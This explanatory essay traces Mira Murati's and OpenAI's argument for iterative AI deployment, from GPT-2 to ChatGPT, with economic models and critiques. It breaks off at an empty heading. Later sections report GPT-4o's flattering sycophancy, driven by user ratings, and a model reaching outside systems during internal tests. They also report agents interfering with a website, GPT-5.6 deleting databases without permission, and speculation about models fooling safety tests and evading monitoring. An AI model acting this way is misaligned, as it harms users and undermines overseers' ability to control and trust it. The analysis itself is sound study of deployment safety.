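# Mira Murati's argument that releasing AI gradually makes it safer

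## What Murati argued and where the policy came from

As chief technology officer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, Mira Murati argued that AI developers find out what is dangerous about their systems by releasing them to users in controlled steps. OpenAI calls this practice iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable AI systems, each to a widening group of users, and using the lessons to make the next one safer. The alternative is to keep a system in the laboratory until its makers think they understand it. Murati defended gradual release in interviews from 2022 to 2024, but the policy is older and other people wrote most of it down, so her statements need to be treated separately from the company's.

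Murati joined OpenAI in 2018 and became its vice president of applied AI and partnerships. She became chief technology officer in May 2022, after 18 months of leading research, product and partnerships, as chief executive Sam Altman announced in *OpenAI leadership team update* (2022). Her speaker biography in MIT Technology Review's *Mira Murati* also lists deployment among her duties. Fast Company Middle East's early 2023 profile, *How OpenAI CTO Mira Murati became one of tech’s most influential innovators*, credits her with leading the strategy of testing OpenAI's tools in public. She ran the company for a few days in November 2023, after its board fired Altman. She resigned in September 2024, as O'Brien (2024) reported in *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*, and now heads another AI developer, Thinking Machines Lab.

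A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text; ChatGPT runs on one. An API (application programming interface) is a connection through which customers use a model that stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can monitor customers or withdraw their access. Red-teaming means having people try to make a system fail or cause harm, usually before release. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. For ChatGPT, trainers ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI trained a second model on those rankings and used it to tune the chatbot. Alignment means making an AI system do what its developers and users intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in OpenAI's usage, means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

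### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI had a language model, GPT-2, that could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company worried that people would use the model to write fake news articles, impersonate others and automate spam. It held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and published one about a twelfth of the size. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be the wrong one, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

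At that point, OpenAI had not announced a sequence of releases. It first used the phrase "staged release" in a May update, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's stance. In a staged release, a developer opens one system to successive groups or in successive versions, deciding before each step whether to proceed. The staged release of GPT-2 took nine months. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

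In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained on OpenAI's behalf why the company had waited. They wanted time to study a smaller model before acting on a larger one. They also wanted to give researchers time to work on countermeasures, and the public time to get used to a world in which it is wise to "mistrust everything they read a little more".

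OpenAI's decisions between steps were open, at least formally. In August it wrote in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that a finding from one of its research partners, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to publish the largest one. Researchers at Cornell University then asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. The small gain made OpenAI more willing to publish. But the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI still published the full model in November, and reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

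That evidence was limited because it came largely from watching public websites and forums, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that states and sophisticated criminal groups would be much harder to observe. Other developers had also released larger models since August, so OpenAI had less to gain by holding back. OpenAI did pause to check for problems before each release, but nobody learned what would have made it change course. It also could not have withdrawn a version once released, because it published GPT-2 with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the model's numerical parameters, run them and alter them.

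Murati's name is not on the February post or its May update, but she signed the next document in the series, OpenAI (2020), with Greg Brockman and Peter Welinder. It announced in June 2020 that OpenAI was offering GPT-3, a much more capable successor, through an API. The signatories gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Sales would pay for research, safety and policy work; the models were too large and expensive for most small firms to run themselves; and OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing who had access. Since nobody could predict all the uses, they wrote, it "feels inherently safer" to start narrow and widen access over time. OpenAI therefore started with a private beta. It would review every application before it went live, considering how open-ended it was and who would use it, and cut off customers caught harassing or spamming people.

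With GPT-2, each step was the release of a larger version to everyone, but the API let OpenAI release GPT-3 by gradually adding users and, for the first time, remove access later. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) gave an example of using this control. It had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its hosted models, which it could not have done had they been running the models on their own hardware. A developer keeps this control only as long as the weights stay private. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

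In March 2022, OpenAI wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, partly because the misuse it encountered, such as spam for dubious medical products, was often not the kind it had feared most. It still described starting with a small user base as part of its method, although it had recently ended the waiting list for the API. The post thanks Murati, among others, for feedback.

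OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In a section headed "iterative deployment", it called the chatbot the latest step in that process and said its safeguards drew on lessons from GPT-3 and Codex, a model that writes computer code. OpenAI asked users to report harmful answers, especially those that came up in ordinary use without deliberate provocation, and expected to apply what it learned to more capable systems.

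Two documents from early 2023 extended the case for this practice to AGI. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published that February, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it would give people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulation, "while the stakes are relatively low". Deploying weaker systems first would also leave fewer situations in which the world has only one chance to get things right. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, for example if deployment helped malicious actors or sped up an unsafe race.

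*Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) is more practical. OpenAI wrote that it tests systems before release but that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because it cannot predict all the ways people will benefit from them or abuse them. It therefore releases new systems with safeguards to a "steadily broadening group of people" and corrects them as it goes. It also wrote that society needs time to adjust, and that using the tools had brought people into the discussion more effectively than hearing about them could have.

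OpenAI later revised its account of how this policy began. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) attributes the company's caution over GPT-2 to an older belief that AGI would arrive in one jump. But Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, holds that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

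### What Murati said

Murati's own general statements are shorter and looser than the company's. Three interviews from the first months of 2023 contain most of the substance.

Murati described to Fast Company a loop in which developers put the technology "in contact with reality", see how people use it and where it falls short, and feed that back into development. She said developers can make progress "in a vacuum", but asked how they would then know they were moving in the right direction. In context, this argument is at least as much about usefulness as about safety. She also said that contact with users shows whether a technology solves real problems or is only a novelty, and she made the remark about the vacuum while discussing education.

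Murati came closer to an explicit safety argument in TIME's interview *The Creator of ChatGPT Thinks AI Should Be Regulated* (5 February 2023). Asked about schools that were banning ChatGPT, she said that once a developer opens a system to as many people as possible, with different backgrounds and expertise, those people will surprise the developer in good and bad ways. She thought it important for companies like OpenAI to bring AI into public consciousness in a "controlled and responsible" way.

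Murati made the argument most clearly in an interview with the Associated Press, which SecurityWeek reprinted as *Insider Q&A*. The interview dates from April 2023 at the latest, since Techlife News carried it on April 29 as *Q&A* (2023). Murati said that building the technology in a laboratory is not enough. Developers need real-world use to find its weaknesses and "breakage points", and they should try to get that feedback in a way that is "controlled and low risk". She also said that OpenAI's thinking about the best and safest way to deploy had evolved a lot in five years, and that this was probably the starkest change since she joined and a good one. She did not describe the old view or the new one, but the company's record suggests what she had in mind. In 2019 OpenAI withheld a model because it might be dangerous, and by 2022 it was releasing one partly to learn whether it was dangerous.

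### The argument in steps

Murati never set her case out as a formal argument. Put together from her interviews and OpenAI's documents, it runs roughly like this.

1. Laboratories mispredict the risks of their systems. Murati states this in a mild form: users surprise developers, and laboratory work is insufficient. She does not call testing before release useless, and she told the Associated Press that OpenAI had spent six months on the safe development and deployment of GPT-4.
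2. Use reveals those risks. She states that use exposes weaknesses. She also needs, and leaves unstated, the claim that the dangerous weaknesses are among those that show up, and that the developer notices them in time. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-2 could pick up amateurs on a forum far more easily than a government.
3. Early errors are cheap and the developer can correct them. "Controlled and low risk" is how she thinks developers should try to proceed, which is different from saying that they succeed. The API announcement she signed supplies a reason to believe in correction, since OpenAI can change or end access. That the errors are cheap is OpenAI's claim, from February 2023; she takes it for granted.
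4. Lessons carry over to stronger systems. She states part of this. In the interviews she talks about feeding lessons back into the technology, and the 2020 announcement goes further, with its hope that early customers' experience will help make future systems safe. Unstated is the continuity assumption, the premise that AI advances in steps small enough for lessons from one system to hold for the next.
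5. The public needs experience of AI in order to prepare for it. She comes close. She wants AI brought into public consciousness and wants everyone to get involved, but it is OpenAI that says people must try the systems for themselves. Neither of them shows that people and governments will use the time to prepare.
6. Therefore developers should release early, in controlled steps. The control is explicit in what she says. "Early" is an inference from her objection to working in a vacuum, and when the Associated Press asked about GPT-4 she stressed how slow its rollout had been.

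It is hard to learn a lot from users while keeping mistakes small. Murati says the surprises come from opening a system to as many different people as possible. A private beta with vetted customers is easier to control but produces fewer surprises. OpenAI began with a private beta for GPT-3 and later made ChatGPT free to the public. Fast Company Middle East cited an estimate that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months. OpenAI describes both releases as iterative deployment. Someone who accepts all five premises could defend either a year of closed trials or a public launch next week, because the premises don't specify how fast the group of users should grow.

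### Regulation alongside release

The premises also leave open who should decide on the pace, and Murati did not want to leave that to the developers alone. She told TIME that OpenAI was "a small group of people" and needed far more outside input, including from regulators and governments, and that it was not too early for them to step in. Mollman (2023) observed in *ChatGPT must be regulated and A.I. ‘can be used by bad actors’* that executives don't normally encourage more regulation of their own industries. When the Associated Press asked whether governments should regulate these systems, Murati answered "Yeah, absolutely", and said that developers had begun to agree on basic safety standards for deployment but that much more needed to happen.

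She wanted this to happen while releases continued. In the same interview she rejected an open letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. She said some of the risks in it were "completely valid", but that signing a letter was not an effective way to build safety mechanisms or coordinate companies.

OpenAI's documents from that period were more specific than Murati was. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company favoured independent audits before new releases and public standards for when a developer should stop training a model or withdraw it from use. In *Our approach to AI safety*, it said regulation was needed to ensure developers adopted rigorous safety evaluations. In the two interviews where she called for regulation, Murati named no particular rule and no authority that could block a release.

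Murati returned to the subject in June 2026, after leaving OpenAI, in her first major media appearance in about 18 months. She argued that too few people make the important decisions about AI, at OpenAI and across the industry. According to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* (2026), she was less concerned about any one leader's character than about the lack of structural checks on all of them.

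## How developers learn from users, and what they miss

Murati gave her fullest account of learning from users in August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT came out. She was speaking at a public event with Reid Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Hoffman's venture capital firm, Greylock, held the event and posted the video on 27 September as *AI's Human Factor* (2022). Murati took most of her examples from GPT-3, which by then had gone through the whole loop once.

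### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

Murati told Greylock that OpenAI at first let customers use GPT-3 for search and for classification (sorting texts into categories), but was "not quite comfortable with open-ended generation". Unlike a classifier, which can only pick the wrong label, a model that writes freely can produce a fake review or bad medical advice. OpenAI then had outside experts red-team the model, asked trusted users where it failed, and widened access as it came to understand the risks better.

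Watching customers changed OpenAI's view of the risks. Murati said the company had been convinced that misinformation would be the most important one, but found in practice that spam was "a much bigger risk that we had to focus on". She said the same had happened with DALL-E, its image generator, but gave no details.

*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, a review OpenAI wrote five months earlier, supports Murati's account that misuse surprised the company. It reports that OpenAI stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than political disinformation. OpenAI hadn't foreseen some of these uses and hadn't expected others to be so common. The review mentions medical spam and role-play of racist fantasies, but it doesn't call spam the biggest risk, as Murati did, and it gives no breakdown of incidents. Murati may have seen internal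 figures, but monitoring, as with GPT-2, catches careless users more easily than skilled ones. OpenAI therefore learned which misuse was common and visible, but other misuse may have done more damage.

A footnote in the same review gives a better example of the loop. OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's answers because it expected propagandists to want long articles. It then ran a pilot with longer outputs and found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. It came to believe that short posts boosting misleading content could be the greater danger. OpenAI needed only a small pilot to learn this, but it could hardly have done so by studying the model alone, because the answer depended on what customers were trying to do.

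After observing and mitigating problems, OpenAI retrained its models. GPT-3 produced made-up information and gave no indication when it lacked an answer. Murati said OpenAI used feedback from API users, together with RLHF, to make InstructGPT, a series of more reliable models that became the default in the API. She thought this was the first time safety had moved from theory into practice. She also liked that customers preferred the safer model, because other developers would then have to match it. OpenAI had people check the model's output in sensitive uses, but she said this would not scale to more powerful systems.

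### What the InstructGPT study measured

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work. Customers contributed less of the feedback than Murati's summary suggests. They supplied prompts, mostly by typing them into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where the company notified them that it might train on their data. The researchers used nothing from customers' finished products. About 40 paid contractors supplied the judgements, writing example answers to some prompts and ranking four to nine alternative answers to others. OpenAI then tuned GPT-3 on both, using RLHF for the rankings.

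The contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

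The toxicity results were weaker. When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for something toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues thought the model's greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. Murati was right that safety and usefulness went together here, but a model that follows instructions better is also more useful to someone with bad intentions.

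A comparison in the InstructGPT study, which Murati did not mention, is good evidence for learning from real use. The researchers also tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time, partly because the public collections leaned towards classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A version of GPT-3 trained only on the contractors' model answers, with no ranking step, also did slightly better than the FLAN and T0 versions, so the ranking method doesn't explain the whole gap, and knowing what people wanted helped. But for most of the project OpenAI admitted API users from a waiting list that began with its own employees' contacts, so this is evidence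 for a modest beta, not for a launch to the whole public.

Developers can learn little about dangerous capabilities from this work. The researchers stopped asking contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because that required too much speculation about how someone would use it. They used narrower categories instead, such as harmful advice or encouragement of violence, but most of these came up too rarely to show a statistically significant difference between models. They did not test whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that because they worked on current systems, they did not face the problems that arise only with superhuman ones, so the method relies on the continuity assumption.

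### Why OpenAI released ChatGPT

Murati explained the release of ChatGPT as another round of learning from users. She told the Associated Press, in the interview SecurityWeek reprinted, that customers had been using the underlying technology through the API for months, so OpenAI was highly confident that it knew the model's limitations. OpenAI adapted the model to dialogue and tested it with a small, trusted group, then found that the bottleneck was getting more information from people. So it opened ChatGPT to the public as "a research preview, not a product", intending to use the feedback to make the model more aligned.

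She gave a similar account in a television interview from her time as chief technology officer, which GrokVerse reposted as *Meet the Mind Behind ChatGPT* (2025). Asked about the decision to go ahead, she said OpenAI had reached a point where it could benefit from learning how people used the system and what its risks and limitations were. She added that it wanted to start making the public aware of the technology.

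Both accounts are plausible and consistent with each other, but OpenAI badly misjudged how big a step it was taking with ChatGPT, which also set off a race among rivals. Murati told the Associated Press that the company had not anticipated the level of excitement or the number of users. OpenAI had decided who could use GPT-3 and for what, but ChatGPT was open to anyone who signed up, and calling it a research preview did nothing to limit the numbers. OpenAI could still change the model or switch it off, but it had given up most of its control over how many people a mistake would reach.

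### When more users are worth the extra harm

Rare failures are more likely to appear when more people use a model. Suppose, for illustration, that a model fails harmfully once in every 100,000 uses on average, and that each use is an independent trial. The chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ. In 10,000 tests before release, this is about 10%, so the developer will probably see no failures. In a million uses, it is above 99.99%, with about ten harmful failures expected.

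Gradual release is worthwhile if the failure is a garbled answer that users spot and report. Ten people lose a few minutes, and a fix spares about a thousand others over the next hundred million uses.

Suppose the failure is hard to notice, and the developer hears about only one case in a hundred. The chance of learning about it from a million uses drops back to about 10%, no better than the laboratory tests, and the ten people are still harmed. Delay is just as bad, because if the model gets a million uses a day and the harm takes a month to show, about 300 cases will have occurred before anyone notices the first. If the harm is irreversible, a fix protects only later users. Developers reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 had deleted files and whole databases without permission, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Such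 a failure is easy to see, but withdrawing the model doesn't restore a database that had no backup.

The illustration understates the value of testing because red-teamers look for failures instead of sampling uses at random. 10,000 well-chosen tests can therefore reveal far more problems than 10,000 ordinary conversations. Such testing works best for harms somebody has already imagined, so the case for learning from users is strongest for harms nobody has thought of.

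### Two economic models

Economists have studied a similar trade-off for society as a whole, and their advice depends heavily on where they assume knowledge comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new, faster-growing one. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Society learns about this risk by waiting. As long as nothing goes wrong, the estimated probability μ that a disaster will ever come falls according to dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the rate at which it would arrive.

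A planner in this model starts with the least dangerous sectors and adds the others as confidence grows. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that disaster has an initial probability of 20%, that it would arrive in 20 years on average, and that half of sectors would be stuck. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%, because faster growth also increases the potential damage.

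In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody learns by using the technology. They chose that assumption for simplicity and defended it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also noted that early adoption might help society learn, and left experimentation for future work.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reverses the assumption. His model has two periods. Adoption brings a benefit *b* and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the scale of adoption, so without adoption there is no learning. If society can undo its choice, it should adopt fully at once whenever the probability of harm is below (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*), where δ is the weight it puts on the second period. (Gans's draft prints a minus sign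 in the denominator, but the payoffs in his proof give a plus.)

Suppose, as an illustration, that the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, the weight on the second period is 0.9 and the probability of harm is 35%. Full adoption loses 0.4 on average in the first period. But there is a 65% chance that the technology proves safe, in which case the second-period benefit is worth 0.9. That adds about 0.59 to the average, more than the first-period loss, so the experiment is worthwhile. If society cannot undo adoption, then with the same numbers it is best not to start. If the probability of harm is 26% instead, the best irreversible choice is a trial at a little under half scale.

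The table gives Gans's results for early adoption, compared with a world in which nobody learns. An optimist here is a planner who already expects the benefits to outweigh the harm.

| Source of learning | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; can be faster for a pessimist |
| Laboratory work or waiting | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

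Murati's argument applies to harms that are hard to assess without real deployment, and it is strongest when those harms can be reversed. Some real cases may not meet both conditions. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, gives disruption to education as one of Gans's examples of a harm that is hard to assess without real deployment. Acemoglu and Lensman use education as an example of irreversibility, because once chatbots are in secondary schools, it may be impossible to remove them even if they clearly harm learning. Both points could be true, and together they favour a limited trial in some schools.

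Gans's policy advice is close to this. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he opposed a pause and recommended more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. The private beta of GPT-3 fits that description much better than the release of ChatGPT does. In both economic models, a benevolent planner sets the ideal pace, but Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt the technology too quickly.

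### When users reward the fault

In April 2025, seven months after Murati resigned, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI published a detailed account of its mistakes, which makes the episode a useful test of how well developers learn from users, though not of Murati's decisions.

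According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' response instead, and later called this the wrong decision.

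OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days, and OpenAI could fix the problem this quickly only because it had kept the model on its own computers.

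But five days is a long time for a product as widely used as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each had sent just one message a week, that would have been a million uses about every 20 minutes.

User feedback had also helped cause the fault. The update added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as a model exploiting the quirks of the people who rate it instead of giving better answers. The comparison test had the same weakness, since people who enjoy flattery will tend to prefer the flattering version.

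A larger test group would not have fixed this, because it would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the model, and OpenAI needed to know whether the model was good for them. The warning came from a few employees using their judgement before release, the kind of laboratory evidence that Murati thought insufficient on its own. OpenAI did still learn from public use. It said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier.

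OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to add an opt-in trial phase in some cases. These changes are sensible, but they work best for faults that become obvious within a weekend. They could miss someone who grows dependent on a chatbot over several months, because that person may give it a thumbs-up every day. Murati had seen the danger in general terms in *Meet the Mind Behind ChatGPT*, where she urged great care in putting powerful systems in front of vulnerable people because "we still don't understand all the ways in which this could affect people".

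### Harm before release

A developer starts learning from users when it gives somebody access, but in 2026 OpenAI disclosed incidents that began before that point. An unreleased model reached outside systems during internal tests of its cyber abilities, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, OpenAI cited the incident as a sign of the growing risks from more capable systems.

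Staged release offers no protection here and yields no feedback from customers, because no stage of release had begun. Outsiders may notice that something happened to their systems, but they have no reason to know which model caused it, so the developer's own monitoring matters much more. That monitoring may be getting harder. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning of Astra, then an upcoming model, could reveal about potential misbehaviour.

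Other developers and the public can learn from such incidents only if the company reports them. OpenAI initially did not disclose one case in which its agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had interfered with an outside website. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents* recounts that the company said the case was similar to others it had already shared, and conceded that it needed standards for disclosure. OpenAI then began writing a voluntary framework. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover these events, and argued for extending the laws.

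The incidents also weaken the case for the cautious alternative to Murati's policy, which is to keep a model in the laboratory until its developer understands it. The developer is still running the model there, and an agent with a route to the internet can do harm from the laboratory. By September 2026 OpenAI wanted a check well before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, for use inside the company and for release to customers. Murati's interviews had dealt almost entirely with release to customers.

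## Small steps, public preparation and the power to hold back

Murati also argued that gradual release helps everyone outside the company, because people who use AI while it is still fairly weak come to understand it and can prepare for stronger versions. She made this argument most fully in June 2024, in three public conversations held about three months before she resigned from OpenAI.

### Sharing responsibility by sharing access

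In *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati on ScarJo Controversy, Sam Altman & Disinfo Fears*, the journalist Kara Swisher (2024) asked Murati about the saying that whoever invents the ship also invents the shipwreck. Murati disagreed with it. She said that engineering, her own background, always carries risks, and that people manage them by taking responsibility for them. She said developers cannot do this alone and have to give people access and tools so that they can share the responsibility. OpenAI usually released a system to a small group, looked for edge cases (unusual situations in which the system misbehaves) and expanded access once it felt confident about handling them. Murati thought the biggest risk was that people would misunderstand what the technology could do and how it could go wrong.

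She said something similar at Dartmouth. *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024) reports that she thought ChatGPT's most significant effect was perhaps to give people "a real intuitive sense" of what AI can do and of its risks. She also told Fortune that the models inside the laboratories were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. In the same remark, she called this a completely different path from that of earlier technologies, one that lets people prepare for advanced AI (Willison, 2024).

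People learn some things about AI best by using it. A lawyer who has caught a chatbot inventing a court case will check the next citation more carefully than one who has only read a warning. But through everyday use, people mostly learn about failures they can see. Murati told Swisher that she worried about AI's power to persuade people and even to control what they do. People learn little about that risk by using AI, because someone persuaded by a chatbot will usually think they made up their own mind.

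At Dartmouth, Murati added that capability and safety "go hand-in-hand", because it is easier to tell a smarter system what not to do. If she is right, each new model should be easier to control than the last. InstructGPT only partly supports her, because it was also better at following harmful instructions. Her argument also depends on the smarter model not working against the person directing it.

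### Voice Engine and Sora

While Murati was in charge of its technology, OpenAI held back Voice Engine, a model that copies a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI built the model in late 2022, and its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes what the company did next. In summer 2023 the company demonstrated the model to senior policymakers. That September it used Voice Engine for ChatGPT's spoken replies, with voices from professional actors, and in November it gave developers six preset voices. Late that year it also began private trials of copied voices with a few partners. In March 2024, OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) announced that the company would preview the copying feature but not release it widely.

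OpenAI had therefore sorted the uses of one model by risk and allowed the safer ones first. Its partners needed the speaker's explicit consent and had to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. For any broad release, OpenAI wanted to verify that the speaker had knowingly taken part and to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It also urged society to prepare, for example by no longer using voice recognition to protect bank accounts.

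According to its current developer guide, OpenAI still lets only eligible customers copy a voice, and the person whose voice is copied must record a set consent phrase. Any API customer can create a voice from a written description, which doesn't copy anyone's voice.

This is close to the process Murati described to Swisher, but it also counts against her view that people need access to share responsibility. One convincing demonstration of Voice Engine is enough to show a bank manager that voice recognition is no longer secure, without giving fraudsters access to the tool.

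OpenAI's caution also did little to keep voice cloning away from the public. Fortune (2024) reported at the time that several start-ups were already selling it, and that New Hampshire authorities were investigating robocalls that imitated President Joe Biden. OpenAI's rival xAI now lets customers in every US state except Illinois upload a voice sample and use the cloned voice immediately. OpenAI avoided adding to the problem and gave people a useful warning by holding back, but one company can't control how quickly a technology spreads through society.

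OpenAI took a similar approach to Sora, which generates video from text. In February 2024 it gave the model only to selected testers, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Testing AI-Generated Voice Mimicry in Limited Private Preview* (2024). In June Murati told Swisher that OpenAI had no date for a public release. Red-teamers and some content creators were helping to make the system robust, and OpenAI was still working out how to make it useful. Creators had earlier helped design DALL-E's interface. OpenAI opened Sora to paying customers that December, after Murati had left. Artists are well placed to judge whether a video tool is useful, and red-teamers can look for ways to abuse it. But a fake video mostly harms the people who watch it or appear in it, and a developer learns little about them from a trial among users.

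### How small the steps are

Gradual release only works if developers have time to learn from one system before a very different one arrives. OpenAI made this assumption explicit in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. In its view, if AI jumps suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, developers can only practise for that moment by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. If AGI is instead one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI held the second view and concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

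It hedged this conclusion, writing that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and that the risks of some future model might outweigh its benefits. In that case, it might deploy the model in a constrained environment, limit access to trusted users, or keep the model private and release only its output, such as the design of a vaccine.

Murati's expectations don't fit well with the assumption that each step will be small. She told Swisher that the next large model could bring a big leap, like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though she said OpenAI didn't know yet.

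The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for now but thinks OpenAI relies far too heavily on the assumption that AI progress is continuous. He lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 (OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering) and Deep Research (an agent that writes research reports) as plausible jumps. He worries most about a future threshold at which safeguards stop working just as models become capable enough to make failures dangerous. He thinks the two would probably happen together, because greater capability is a main cause of both. A model that could fool its safety tests could probably also evade monitoring, so several layers of protection might fail at once. Developers would by then have learned from years of successful releases to trust methods that no longer worked. Mowshowitz therefore thinks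 gradual release is worthwhile only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop".

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has a more practical objection. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he says that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. But some of OpenAI's new systems could differ a lot from those it had deployed before.

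The best reply is that a developer can expand access in small steps even when capability jumps. If a model is surprisingly strong, its developer can give it to fifty people for six months. Mowshowitz comes close to this himself when he says that developers can responsibly move faster with closed models, because they have better options if something goes wrong. Limiting access works well against misuse and ordinary faults, but less well against a model that behaves while a few testers are watching and misbehaves later. It doesn't help with harm during internal testing.

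Miles Brundage objected to where OpenAI placed the burden of proof. OpenAI had attributed its caution over GPT-2 to the old belief in a sudden jump. Brundage, who took part in the discussions about that release, wrote that "none of it" rested on that belief. As Nolan reported, he called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had published the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He feared that OpenAI was now treating concerns as alarmist and would "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He considered this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

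OpenAI's statement is more careful than that. It says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and a company that plans for restricted release isn't committed to shipping everything. Completely reversing the burden of proof wouldn't work, because if some risks appear only in use, no developer can prove a model safe before anyone uses it. But the dates of the GPT-2 releases support Brundage's account, and the caution wasn't necessarily a mistake just because little went wrong. As Mowshowitz argues, OpenAI was testing whether the model was harmless while it could still stop. It couldn't recall the smaller versions, but it could have withheld the largest. OpenAI's statement leaves decisions about how much evidence should halt a release to a separate document, the Preparedness Framework.

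### The gap between laboratory and public

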